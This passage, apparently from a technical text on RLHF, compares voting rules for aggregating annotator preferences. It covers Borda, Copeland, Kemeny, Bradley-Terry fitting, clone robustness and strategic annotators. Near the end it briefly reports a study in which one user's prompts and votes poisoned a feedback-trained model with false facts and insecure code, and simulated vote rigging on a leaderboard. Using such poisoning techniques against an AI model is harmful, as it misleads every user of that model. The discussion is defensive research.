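She should therefore choose the distribution deliberately, keep it fixed while annotators work, and report it along with the voting rule. If she uses the base model's own distribution, the rule ranks A and B by how well each compares with what the model would otherwise have produced. A larger sample then makes the ranking more stable, but the ranking still depends on the base model.

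The alternative is to let other responses matter only when majorities conflict. On the five-annotator profile, this means choosing A, the Condorcet winner, but a developer who accepts Maskin's argument about strength of preference would choose B.

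## Comparing rules that output a single ranking

The disagreement over A and B in the five-annotator profile reflects an eighteenth-century one between Borda and Condorcet. Borda wanted every place in every ranking to count, while Condorcet wanted the majority to decide each pair. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules, both from the twentieth century, extend Condorcet's idea to profiles in which the majorities form a cycle.

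### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny as procedures

The Borda count gives a response one point for each response that an annotator ranks below it, so a response's total score equals the number of votes it receives across all its pairwise contests.

Copeland's rule, which Arthur Copeland described in 1951, gives a response one point for each contest it wins, regardless of the margin, so a 3–2 win counts the same as a 5–0 win.

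Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, returns the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the annotators' pairwise preferences.

| Rule | Five-annotator profile | Cyclic profile |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | B 7, A 6, C 2, so B > A > C | R 6, Q 5, P 4, S 3, so R > Q > P > S |
| Copeland | A 2, B 1, C 0, so A > B > C | Q and R tie on 2, P and S tie on 1 |
| Kemeny | A > B > C, contradicting 4 of 15 preferences | Q > R > S > P, contradicting 6 of 18 |

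Copeland's rule often produces ties because it has few possible scores. On the cyclic profile, the final order depends on the tie-break. Breaking ties by Borda score gives R > Q > P > S, and breaking them by direct contest gives Q > R > S > P. Kemeny's rule can also return several rankings, as it does on the cyclic profile without S.

None of the rules requires knowing which annotator gave which answer. Borda and Kemeny need the vote count for each pair, and Copeland needs only each pair's winner. Social choice theorists call rules like Copeland, which depend only on the majority relation, C1 rules (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*).

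Developers already measure a reward model's accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which the annotator's preferred response has the higher reward. Kemeny's ranking contradicts as few preferences as possible, so it has the highest accuracy any ranking can reach on the data. In the five-annotator profile, it matches 11 of 15 comparisons, against 10 of 15 for the Borda order. In the cyclic profile, the figures are 12 and 10 of 18. Accuracy is a poor training target because a small change in the rewards usually leaves it unchanged, so it gives no indication of how to adjust them.

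### Which criteria each rule meets

Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) requires a rule to return the majority relation whenever that relation is itself a ranking. Condorcet consistency requires a rule to put the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. Condorcet consistency therefore still applies when there is a cycle below the Condorcet winner, where PMC does not, but it constrains only the top place in the ranking.

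*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) adapts Condorcet consistency to reward models by requiring a reward lead larger than some margin ε, because a tiny lead barely changes a policy's probabilities.

The other criteria are about equal treatment and about responding sensibly to support:

- Anonymity: the result stays the same if annotators swap rankings.
- Neutrality: if the developer swaps the names of two responses in every ranking, their places in the result swap too.
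- Monotonicity: if X comes first and an annotator moves X up without reordering the others, X still comes first.

Instant runoff violates monotonicity, because moving the winner higher in some rankings can make it lose. Suppose 6 annotators rank X > Y > Z, 5 rank Z > X > Y, 4 rank Y > Z > X and 2 rank Y > X > Z. Z has the fewest first places and drops out, and X beats Y 11–6. If the last two annotators move X to the top, Y drops out instead, and Z beats X 9–8.

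| | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC | No | Yes | Yes |
| Condorcet consistency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weak Pareto | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymity and neutrality, if ties stand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work for n responses, given the pairwise counts | About n² steps | About n² steps | Grows exponentially with known exact methods |

(All three violate IIA, as Arrow's theorem says they must.)

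The five-annotator profile shows both of Borda's failures. Kemeny satisfies PMC because a majority ranking contradicts the fewest preferences on every pair. It satisfies Condorcet consistency because moving a Condorcet winner to the top from any lower position reduces the number of contradicted preferences. Copeland satisfies both because a Condorcet winner wins every pairwise contest, and each response in a majority ranking wins one more contest than the response ranked just below it.

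Copeland also satisfies weak Pareto. If everyone prefers X to Y, then anyone who prefers Y to some Z also prefers X to Z, so X beats every response that Y beats. X also beats Y, so it has at least one more win than Y.

A computer can find a Kemeny ranking quickly when the list is short. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at most nine responses at a time, and nine responses have 362,880 possible rankings, few enough to check them all. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every profile as the list grows. The harder problem is that a Kemeny ranking covers only the responses in the list, whereas a developer needs rewards for responses that nobody has compared.

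### Why Bradley-Terry fitting gives the Borda order

Let p(X, Y) be the share of annotators who prefer X to Y, and suppose that every pair counts equally. The Bradley-Terry loss is then

L = −Σ [p(X, Y) log σ(r(X) − r(Y)) + p(Y, X) log σ(r(Y) − r(X))],

with one term for each pair. Its derivative with respect to the reward of X is

∂L/∂r(X) = Σ [σ(r(X) − r(Y)) − p(X, Y)],

where the sum runs over all the other responses Y. At the minimum this derivative is zero, so

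Σ p(X, Y) = Σ σ(r(X) − r(Y)).

The left side is X's Borda total divided by the number of annotators, and the right side is the total that the fitted model predicts for X. The fitted model therefore matches every response's total wins, even if it mispredicts every pair.

To turn this into a statement about order, add ½ to both sides. Since σ(0) = ½, the right side becomes a sum over all the responses, X included:

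F(r(X)), where F(t) = Σ σ(t − r(Y)).

F is now the same function for every response, and it increases with t. One response therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues give a more general version of this proof.

The rewards fitted earlier to the five-annotator profile (A 0, B 0.31, C −1.24) predict these shares:

| Pair | Actual share | Predicted share |
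|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

An 18-point underestimate for A against B offsets an 18-point overestimate for A against C, so A's total is correct. B outranks A, even though 60% of the annotators prefer A to B, because B's unanimous win over C counts for more than A's two narrow wins.

The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum and that each response's reward can vary freely. Rewards may not vary freely in a model with limited features. The loss has no minimum if the responses split into two groups and every annotator prefers everything in one group to everything in the other, because widening the reward gap between the groups then always lowers the loss. Adding a small penalty on the squared rewards, λ · Σ r(X)², ensures that a minimum exists. The penalty adds 2λt to F, which still increases with t, so the rewards still follow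 the Borda order.

### From chess tournaments to language models

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that sets actual wins equal to predicted wins to Ernst Zermelo, who studied the scoring of tournaments in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and later writers restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. Under that assumption, the link to Borda is harmless because a response with a higher reward wins a majority against any response with a lower one, so Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all return the order of the true rewards.

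Anderson and colleagues published nearly the same result in 2009, in a paper on Borda voting and Zermelo's ranking, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF. The equation holds for any preferences, including those that no reward function can represent. For those preferences, the rules can disagree, and the fit gives the same ranking as Borda.

Direct preference optimization produces the same order. The claim in Stanford's chapter that the method raises each response's probability in proportion to its Borda score is too strong. In the five-annotator profile, B and C have scores of 7 and 2, a ratio of 3.5. At β = 1, training multiplies B's probability by a factor about 4.7 times as large as C's, and a larger β widens that gap without changing the scores.

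### How the sampled responses change the score

If the developer draws the responses for each comparison from a distribution D, the fit ranks them by

Borda(X) = the average of p(X, Y) when Y comes from D,

counting a comparison of X with itself as ½. Common responses therefore weigh more than rare ones. In the five-annotator profile, B's score minus A's is 0.5 · D(C) − 0.1, which is where the 20% threshold for C mentioned earlier comes from.

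Training alone can shift this balance. In the cyclic profile, R scores above Q only if P and S together make up more than a third of the sample. If the base model gives all four responses equally often, they initially make up half, and the fit puts R first. Training at β = 2 then cuts their combined share to about 20%. If the developer collects a second round of comparisons from the trained model and fits a new reward, Q comes first because P and S now make up less than a third of the sample. The order changes even though the annotators' preferences and the loss stay the same.

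The majority ranking in the five-annotator profile doesn't depend on such shares. A beats B 3–2 however often the developer samples C.

### Replacing split labels by the majority's

When several annotators judge the same pair, the developer can keep all their labels or replace them with the majority label. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects use the majority label and treat the minority's labels as noise.

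Replacing each pair's labels with the majority label changes the aggregation rule, because every share above one half becomes 1 and every share below becomes 0. A response's Borda total, computed from these new shares, is the number of majority contests it wins. A Bradley-Terry fit to majority labels therefore ranks responses by Copeland's rule, as long as each pair has the same weight. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls the result Copeland RLHF.

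On the cyclic profile, this fit gives Q and R the same reward, about 1.10 above P and S. On the five-annotator profile, every label becomes A over B, A over C or B over C, so a 60% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. The ranking is A > B > C, but the rewards have no finite solution because larger gaps always fit better. The size of the gaps depends on when training stops or how heavily the developer penalises large rewards. If A leads B by 5 and B leads C by 5, a policy trained at β = 1 from a uniform base returns A more than 99% of the time, compared with 38% under the original labels.

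Majority labels also need enough annotators for each pair. If 60% of the public prefer A to B, the majority of a random panel of five matches the public's 68% of the time, compared with about 85% for a panel of 25 and about 98% for a panel of 101. When the public splits 51–49, a panel of five gets the majority wrong 48% of the time, and the mistaken label counts as much as a correct label for a pair on which the public nearly agrees. A developer with a fixed budget who adds annotators to each pair has to compare fewer pairs.

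### What Xiao and colleagues prove about single labels

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice even though it fails PMC and Condorcet consistency. They propose that it meets both under the labelling conditions developers use. Their theorem about ordinary RLHF assumes that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt. Different annotators may label different pairs, and one annotator's labels may form a cycle.

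With a single label, each share is already 0 or 1, so ordinary fitting and Copeland RLHF are the same procedure. If some response wins all its comparisons, the fit puts it first, and if the labels form a ranking, the fit reproduces it. (The published proof uses the first-order condition, which has no finite solution in these cases. The result still holds as a limit, and it becomes exact with the small penalty on squared rewards.)

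A separate theorem shows that if several annotators each rank all the responses and the developer fits the reward to the majority labels, the fit satisfies PMC, Condorcet consistency and Pareto efficiency. It also satisfies majority consistency, which requires that a response come first if more than half of the annotators rank it first.

Dong and colleagues summarise this work as showing that RLHF meets PMC and Condorcet consistency when a single evaluator labels each comparison, but they leave out the condition that every pair has a label. Halpern and colleagues cite the same work for the link between majority labels and Copeland's rule. Neither result implies that ordinary RLHF follows the majority when it is fitted to several people's conflicting labels on the same pairs, and in the five-annotator profile it does not.

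The single-label theorem also uses "majority" in an unusual way. It means the majority of the labels on a pair, and there is only one. Suppose the developer draws a fresh annotator at random from the five-annotator profile for each of the three pairs. The labels then lead to these results:

| Fitted result | Probability |
|---|---|
| A > B > C | 36% |
| B > A > C | 24% |
| B > C > A | 16% |
| A cycle, so all three tie | 24% |

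The theorem holds in every row, because the fit always agrees with the labels used to produce it. But A, the Condorcet winner among the five annotators, comes first only 36% of the time. In the last row, the fit gives B and C equal rewards even though all five annotators prefer B to C. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary RLHF fails Pareto efficiency in such cases.

InstructGPT's contractors ranked all the responses to a prompt. If only one contractor ranks them, her labels can't form a cycle, and pairwise majority consistency (PMC) only requires the fitted ranking to match hers, which makes her a dictator in the social choice sense for that prompt.

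The theorem has another weakness as an explanation of why RLHF works. A reward model learns from thousands of prompts at once and gives similar responses similar rewards. Suppose many prompts have a response like A, one like B and one like C, with a single random label on each pair. Across the prompts, about 60% of labels favour A over B, about 60% favour A over C, and all favour B over C. These are the same shares as if all five annotators had labelled every pair, so a model that learns one reward for each type of response ranks B first. The single-label assumption therefore does less to keep A, the majority's choice, in first place as the model generalises more.

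Xiao and colleagues regard the agreement with majority rule as a by-product of tight annotation budgets, and they recommend majority labels once developers can pay for several annotators per pair. That advice depends on whether the majority's choice is the right target.

### The case for following the majority

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents the five-annotator profile as a vote on colours and calls the Borda result counterintuitive. Three of the five annotators rank A first, which is a stronger condition than being a Condorcet winner. If the annotators were choosing one response together, those three could reasonably ask why their first choice had lost to their second. Liu and colleagues point out that a fully optimised policy with no KL penalty always returns the Borda winner, and so never returns A.

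Borda can overrule a larger majority when there are more responses to rank. Suppose a share s of annotators ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. With n responses, B wins whenever s is below (n − 1)/n. This threshold is two-thirds with three responses and about 89% with nine. With nine responses and a majority of 85%, A averages 6.8 points per annotator and B averages 7.15.

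Defenders of Borda can reply that, although it may fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, it never ranks first a response that loses to every alternative by majority vote. A Condorcet winner receives more than half the votes in each of its contests, so its Borda score is always above average. A response that loses every contest receives less than half the votes in each, so its score is below average and at least one other response must score higher.

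The sampling problem is a better argument for siding with the majority. Few people would accept an election in which the order of the two leading candidates depended on how many times the ballot listed a third candidate.

### The case for broad acceptability

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding breadth of acceptability more than depth of support. In the five-annotator profile, choosing A gives two annotators their last choice, while choosing B gives everyone their first or second. Maskin's argument about strength of preference also supports choosing B, at least when the responses ranked between A and B are a fair sample.

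The difference grows when the same people disagree on many prompts. Suppose the three A-first annotators belong to one community and the two others to a smaller one, and the profile recurs on every contested topic. Majority rule then always gives the larger community its first choice, which is the smaller community's last choice. The smaller group's annotators can't trade votes or wait for the next election, as a minority in a legislature could.

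Critics argue, however, that Borda makes models bland. Halpern and colleagues report the classic form of this criticism, which is that a response everyone finds tolerable can beat a distinctive one that some people love and others dislike. That seems a real loss when someone asks for a poem.

Majority rule can also select a bland response. Suppose two annotators rank X > Z > Y, two rank Y > Z > X and one ranks Z > X > Y, where X and Y are distinctive poems and Z is a dull one. Z beats each rival 3–2, and Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all put it first, although only one annotator likes it best. Unlike Copeland and Kemeny, Borda can choose the dull response even when most annotators have the same distinctive favourite. For poems, it may be better to let users say what they like instead of asking for a single ranking.

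Even if the developer is only estimating a true ranking, the choice of rule depends on how annotators make mistakes. Suppose each annotator independently judges every pair correctly with the same probability q, above one half. The probability of the data is then q raised to the number of preferences that agree with the true ranking, times 1 − q raised to the number that contradict it. As Peyton Young pointed out in 1988, the ranking that makes the data most probable is therefore Kemeny's. Bradley-Terry instead assumes that people make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is larger. This seems more realistic for most prompts, since few annotators would mistake a superb answer for a terrible one. But the data can contradict this assumption, as they do in the five-annotator profile.

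A developer who has several labels per pair can compute both the Borda and majority orders from the same counts with little extra computation. Where the orders differ, she can read the responses to check whether the Borda winner is a compromise or ranks first because the model produces a weak response too often.

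## Resisting near-duplicate responses and strategic annotators

A weak response that the model often produces may be a variant of a better one. In the five-annotator profile, C could be a clumsier version of B, yet including it changes the Borda winner from A to B without any change in people's preferences. Annotators can cause a similar reversal by misreporting their rankings.

### How clones affect each rule

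Social choice theorists call candidates clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that adding a clone should never change the winner, except by replacing one clone with another. B and C are clones, so the Borda count fails Tideman's test.

Copeland's and Kemeny's rules pass this test whenever there is a Condorcet winner, because a response that beats B by majority also beats any clone of B. In a cycle, they can fail too. R and S are clones in the cyclic profile, and without S, all three rules leave P, Q and R tied. If S is added and the annotators find R and S equally good, each rule splits an annotator's vote between R and S equally. All three rules then put Q first, because Q beats both R and S, while P loses to both.

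Some rules, such as Tideman's ranked pairs, resist near-duplicate responses in general. Ranked pairs accepts majority results from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. But like Kemeny's rule, it only ranks the listed responses and doesn't assign a reward value to any others.

### Why language models produce so many near-duplicates

Halpern and colleagues explain that models often concentrate their probability on a few answers and styles. The same answer then appears in many wordings, and the number of wordings in a dataset depends as much on sampling and filtering as on what people like.

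*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured how similar models' responses to open-ended questions are. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 81% of pairs of responses from the same model had a similarity score above 0.7, and 61.2% scored above 0.8. Different models also gave very similar answers, sometimes with long identical passages, so mixing models is only a partial remedy. *NoveltyBench* (2025) found that larger models tend to give less varied responses than smaller ones from the same family.

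Preference training seems to make near-duplicate responses more common. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises research which found that supervised training on good examples preserved variety while direct preference optimization reduced it. For 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions, the answers after alignment had essentially one meaning. That can be desirable when a question has one right answer, but a developer who collects a second round of comparisons using a trained model's responses should expect more duplicates than in the first.

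Models may still be able to produce varied responses. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems by 16 models and found that the models often repeated themselves on common forms and topics but came close to human variety on unusual prompts. Developers could therefore try asking for unusual responses before correcting for duplicates in the reward.

### A reward model that resists near-duplicates

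Developers can delete exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to define. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, represent each response as a point in space, for instance by its text embedding, and treat nearby points as approximate clones. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response X′ within ε of an existing response X has only these effects:

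- X and X′ receive rewards within δ of each other.
- No existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the data show the population's true split on every pair. It is stricter than Tideman's condition because it protects every reward as well as the winner. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit does not meet the definition, even with a penalty on large rewards.

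Their remedy is to weight the loss. They choose a reference space that stands for all possible responses, and give each sampled response X a weight w(X) equal to the share of that space that lies closer to X than to any other sampled response. The weights sum to one. Training then minimises

L = −Σ w(X) w(Y) p(X, Y) log σ(r(X) − r(Y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(X) r(X)²,

where p(X, Y) is the share of annotators who prefer X to Y and the first sum counts each pair in both orders. When someone adds a copy of X, the two copies roughly divide the weight that X had, so the comparisons with other responses count about as much as before. If R and S divide R's weight in the cyclic profile, and annotators find them equally good, the tie between P, Q and R returns.

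The weighted fit ranks responses by a Borda score in which each opponent counts according to its weight. An even spread over the reference space therefore replaces D, the sampling distribution from the discussion of Bradley-Terry fitting.

Suppose each response in the five-annotator profile is a point on a line. Without C, A is at 0 and B is at 0.9, and the reference space runs from 0 to 1. The midpoint is 0.45, so A has a weight of 0.45 and B has 0.55. Adding C at 1 gives C only the stretch from 0.95 to 1, so its weight is 0.05. Since B overtakes A only if C's weight exceeds 0.2, A stays first. Other positions or a longer reference space can give a different result:

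| Positions | Reference space | Weights of A, B, C | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0, B 0.9, C 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | A |
| A 0, C 0.9, B 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.45, 0.05, 0.50 | B |
| A 0, B 0.9, C 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.225, 0.25, 0.525 | B |

In the second row, C takes most of the weight that B had, and B comes first again. Moving C even closer to B would not help. The theorem of Procaccia and colleagues does not apply here because it assumes that each annotator's reward changes gradually from point to point, so people split almost evenly between near-identical responses. In this example, all five annotators prefer B to C however close the two are. This could happen if C were a copy of B with a typo, since nearly everyone would choose the clean version. The weighted loss therefore handles interchangeable paraphrases better than slightly worse ones.

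In the third row, only the reference space has changed. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds relative to a chosen embedding, distance measure and reference space, so the developer still has to decide what counts as similar. An embedding might put "this mushroom is safe to eat" very close to "this mushroom is not safe to eat". A response far from the others also gets a large weight, whether it is original or gibberish.

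Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers then trained reward models on one dataset without added clones and one with them. With the standard loss, adding clones shifted the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted loss, the average rewards barely changed, and other choices of reference space gave similar results. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that they built this case to show that clones can matter, and that it doesn't show how common the problem is.

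In that test, each response appeared in only one comparison, whereas the theory assumes many comparisons for every pair. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first and comparing the groups. If B and C form one group in the five-annotator profile, A beats that group 3–2. Everyone prefers B to C, so the developer can then rank B above C within the group.

A stable reward doesn't guarantee a balanced policy. Policy training starts from the base model's probabilities, so an answer that the base model gives in many wordings keeps its initial advantage.

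### How annotators can manipulate the Borda count

The three annotators who put A first can undo C's effect by misreporting. If one of them ranks A > C > B in place of A > B > C, B loses a point and ties with A:

| Annotators who switch to A > C > B | A | B | C | Borda ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | 2 | B > A > C |
| One | 6 | 6 | 3 | A and B tie, then C |
| Two | 6 | 5 | 4 | A > B > C |
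| All three | 6 | 4 | 5 | A > C > B |

If all three switch, the Borda count ranks C above B, although all five annotators really prefer B to C. The Borda count is Pareto efficient only with respect to the rankings people submit.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that almost every voting rule has this weakness. A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can ever get a response she likes better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that meet three conditions:

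- The rule picks exactly one winner from every profile, without using chance.
- Annotators may submit any ranking.
- At least three responses can win.

Such a rule is strategyproof only if it has a dictator, an annotator whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

If only two responses can win, majority rule is strategyproof, because voting for the one you like less never helps. RLHF lacks this protection even though most comparison forms show two responses at a time. The Bradley-Terry fit violates IIA, so an annotator's answer about B and C also affects whether A or B ranks higher.

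One way to prevent strategic reporting is to restrict which rankings people may have. If preferences are single-peaked, each annotator can report only a favourite, and the rule can choose the median favourite. In the five-annotator profile, that is A. The two annotators who prefer B can't move the median towards B, because their reports are already on that side.

Returning a full ranking instead of a single winner helps against strategic annotators only when the list is short. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that a voter wants the collective ranking to disagree with hers on as few pairs as possible. Under this assumption, Kemeny's rule with suitable tie-breaking is strategyproof for three responses. But no strategyproof rule can both treat voters equally and respect unanimous preferences when there are five or more responses and an even number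 of voters, or four responses and a number of voters divisible by four.

Lederer also compares how much a voter can gain by misreporting under each rule. The measure is the number of pairs the result orders her way when she misreports, divided by the number when she is honest, in the worst case. This ratio has no upper limit for the Borda count, because an honest voter can get a ranking that contradicts hers on every pair. With nine responses, it is between 27 and 36 for Kemeny's rule and only 7 for the Minimal Compromise rule, which ranks responses by the worst place any voter gives them. On the five-annotator profile, the Minimal Compromise rule puts B first because nobody ranks it last.

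### What strategyproof training costs

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the problem to policies. In their model, each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features. She wants the final policy to score well on her own reward, and she can answer as if her weights were different. They show that one strategic labeler can make a method designed to maximise total welfare perform almost arbitrarily badly by pretending to care strongly about a feature that no labeler cares about.

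They also prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. For example, suppose each of five labelers has a favourite response worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, and a compromise response is worth 0.99 to everyone. If one labeler is a dictator, the method picks her favourite, which gives an average welfare of 0.2, while the compromise would give 0.99.

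Their proposed method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids that limit by making stronger assumptions. It fits a separate set of weights to each labeler's answers, estimates how uncertain each fit is, and takes the median weight on each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the uncertainty allows.

Suppose five labelers give formality weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the first labeler exaggerates her weight to −20, the mean falls to −3, so a method based on the mean would start to favour informal answers. The median stays at 1. She could move it only by reporting a weight above 1, which would make the policy more formal.

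If d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler, the most she can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided her comparisons cover the possible policies well. The loss of average welfare is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

ignoring logarithmic factors and how well the data cover the best policy. More labelers shrink the first term but enlarge the second. Doubling their number requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term the same.

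The method also assumes that the policy can change the average of each feature without affecting the others, which would be difficult for features such as length and detail. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −5, the median is 1 but the mean is −1.4. More labelers won't reduce this gap, so the method approaches the best average welfare only where the median and mean weights are close, as they are when opinions are spread symmetrically.

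A better rule of the same general kind may not exist. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) proves that, in a related setting with three or more people, taking the median of each coordinate is optimal among strategyproof rules that treat everyone equally.

### When honesty is the best strategy under ordinary RLHF

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary RLHF on pooled labels can be strategyproof. This holds when everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, people label without noise, and the trained model faces the same pairs of options as the annotators did.

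That last condition explains why the Borda manipulation doesn't contradict them. In their setting, the model chooses between two given options, and an annotator's welfare is the average value to her of those choices. Because the fitted model matches each response's total wins, her welfare is, up to a constant, the sum over responses of each one's value to her times its Borda score. If she falsely ranks C above B, she moves a vote from B to C, which she likes less, and A's score stays the same, so her welfare can only fall.

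A chatbot, however, writes its own response, and policy training favours the response with the highest reward. In the five-annotator profile with a uniform base model and β = 1, one annotator's false report raises A's probability from 38% to 41%, lowers B's from 51% to 41%, and raises C's from 11% to 18%. She gains only if the value she places on B is less than about a third of the way from C's value to A's. At β = 10, the same false report raises A's probability from about 5% to 50%, while C's remains negligible, so she gains unless she likes A and B almost equally. The harder the developer optimises the policy, the more she can gain by misreporting.

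Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated how much welfare is lost under a strategyproof rule that in effect lets a randomly chosen annotator decide. They used people's judgments about kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, along with 2,387 annotators' judgments about chatbot responses. In theory, the loss can be unlimited if a few people care intensely and a large majority mildly disagrees. In these datasets, the rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. The impossibility results may therefore overstate how much welfare is usually lost to strategyproofness, though some annotators still did worse than they would have under random choices.

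### Who has a reason to misreport

Paid contractors probably have little reason to misreport strategically, since they rarely see how others vote and may never use the finished model. With 500 annotators in the proportions of the five-annotator profile, 100 would have to switch to A > C > B before A caught up with B. A lone contractor has more influence when each pair has only one label, but carelessness seems a more immediate danger than strategic misreporting. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers were biased in one direction, so they don't cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

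The way developers pay contractors can itself give them a motive to misreport, since someone who earns a bonus for matching the majority will try to guess what the majority thinks. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) proposes a payment based on how many pairs an annotator orders the same way as her peers. It proves that honesty is her best reply if the others are honest and opinions are suitably correlated. But an annotator who knows she is in the minority can still profit from hiding it. In the five-annotator profile, someone who honestly reports B > C > A agrees with a randomly chosen colleague on an average of 1.5 of the three pairs, but she would agree on 2.5 if she reported A > B > C.

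Users who rate a chatbot's answers have more reason to manipulate it, because they or people they want to influence will use the result. They also write the prompts, so they affect both which responses are generated and how those responses rank. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single ordinary user, with only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, could cause lasting changes for everyone in a model trained on user feedback. The changes included false facts, fake financial news and less secure code.

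*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes checking users with pairs of responses from two models, one known to be better. Users who regularly choose the better model's response get more weight. This should catch careless users, but a strategic user could answer those pairs honestly and lie only on the topic she wants to influence. The weighting also penalises anyone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style.

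Organised groups can multiply one person's influence. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks on about 1.7 million past votes from the chatbot comparison site. Hundreds of new votes, at most a few hundredths of a percent of the total, were enough to improve a model's rank. Attacks that also rigged votes between other models worked much better than attacks limited to the target model's own comparisons, and the defences tested were not enough. The simulation covered a public leaderboard, where a small change in score can change a rank, and did not test reward training. But strong optimisation can also turn a small change in reward into a large change in a policy's behaviour.

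Limiting the weight of each annotator ID protects against someone who labels thousands of pairs from one account, but not if they open thousands of accounts. A median is also vulnerable, because whoever controls more than half of the accounts controls the result. A developer who wants the public to decide therefore needs either to check that each account belongs to a different person, or to invite a random sample of people and assign the pairs they compare.

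## Making a trained reward model respect unanimous preferences

Even when annotators answer honestly and agree, a trained reward model can score the response they all prefer below the alternative. The Borda count respects unanimous preferences, but the Bradley-Terry fit matches the Borda order only if each response's reward can vary freely. A trained reward model calculates every reward from the same parameters, so a change that improves one comparison also alters others.

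Suppose a reward model for the five-annotator profile can use only one feature of each response, its level of detail, which is 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 for C. The reward is θ times that feature. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at θ ≈ 0.31, which gives A a reward of 0.31, C 0.03 and B 0. The model therefore ranks C above B, although all five annotators prefer B. The 3–2 majorities for A push θ up strongly because A is far more detailed than B and C, which are so close in detail that the unanimous vote for B over C pulls θ down only weakly. A negative θ would give B > C > A, which respects the unanimous preference but has a higher loss.

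Adding a second feature that keeps A, B and C off a straight line would fix this model, because all three rewards could then vary freely and the fit would return to B > A > C. But Ge and colleagues prove that the problem can remain even when the model has every feature that the annotators use.

### Linear social choice

In the setting that Ge and colleagues call linear social choice, each response y has a feature vector x(y), a list of d numbers. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers,

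r(y) = θ₁x₁(y) + … + θ_d x_d(y),

and training chooses the weights θ. Each annotator has her own weights, which the developer doesn't know, and ranks responses by the same kind of sum. Doubling all the weights leaves a ranking unchanged, so only the direction of the weight vector matters for the order. Developers build such a model when they remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, freeze the rest and train a linear layer on its output.

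A linear reward cannot produce every ranking. If three responses lie on a line, it can rank them only from one end to the other, which allows two of the six possible rankings.

Training minimises the sum of ℓ(r(Y) − r(X)) over all cases in which an annotator prefers X to Y. Bradley-Terry uses ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t). Ge and colleagues prove that this kind of training violates both Pareto efficiency and PMC on some profiles if two conditions hold:

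- ℓ is convex and never decreases, or is strictly convex.
- ℓ takes some value below ℓ(0), so the loss can reward a gap between two responses.

The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and the other common convex losses. It holds even when every annotator ranks every response and all pairs count equally, so missing data can't be the cause.

The proof uses three responses, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), and a close copy of each. For the Bradley-Terry loss, suppose 60% of annotators have weights (1, 1) and rank a > b > c, while 40% have weights (−1, 0) and rank c > b > a. All three pairs split 60–40, so the fit spaces a, b and c evenly. A linear reward can do that only by giving the second feature zero weight, and the fitted weights are about (0.27, 0). The copy of c is c′ = (−ε, 2ε), for a very small positive ε. Both groups prefer c′ to c, the first because it has more of the second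 feature and the second because it has less of the first. But the fitted reward of c′ is about −0.27ε, so the model ranks it below c. The model's ranking also violates PMC, since 60% of annotators share one ranking and the model doesn't return it.

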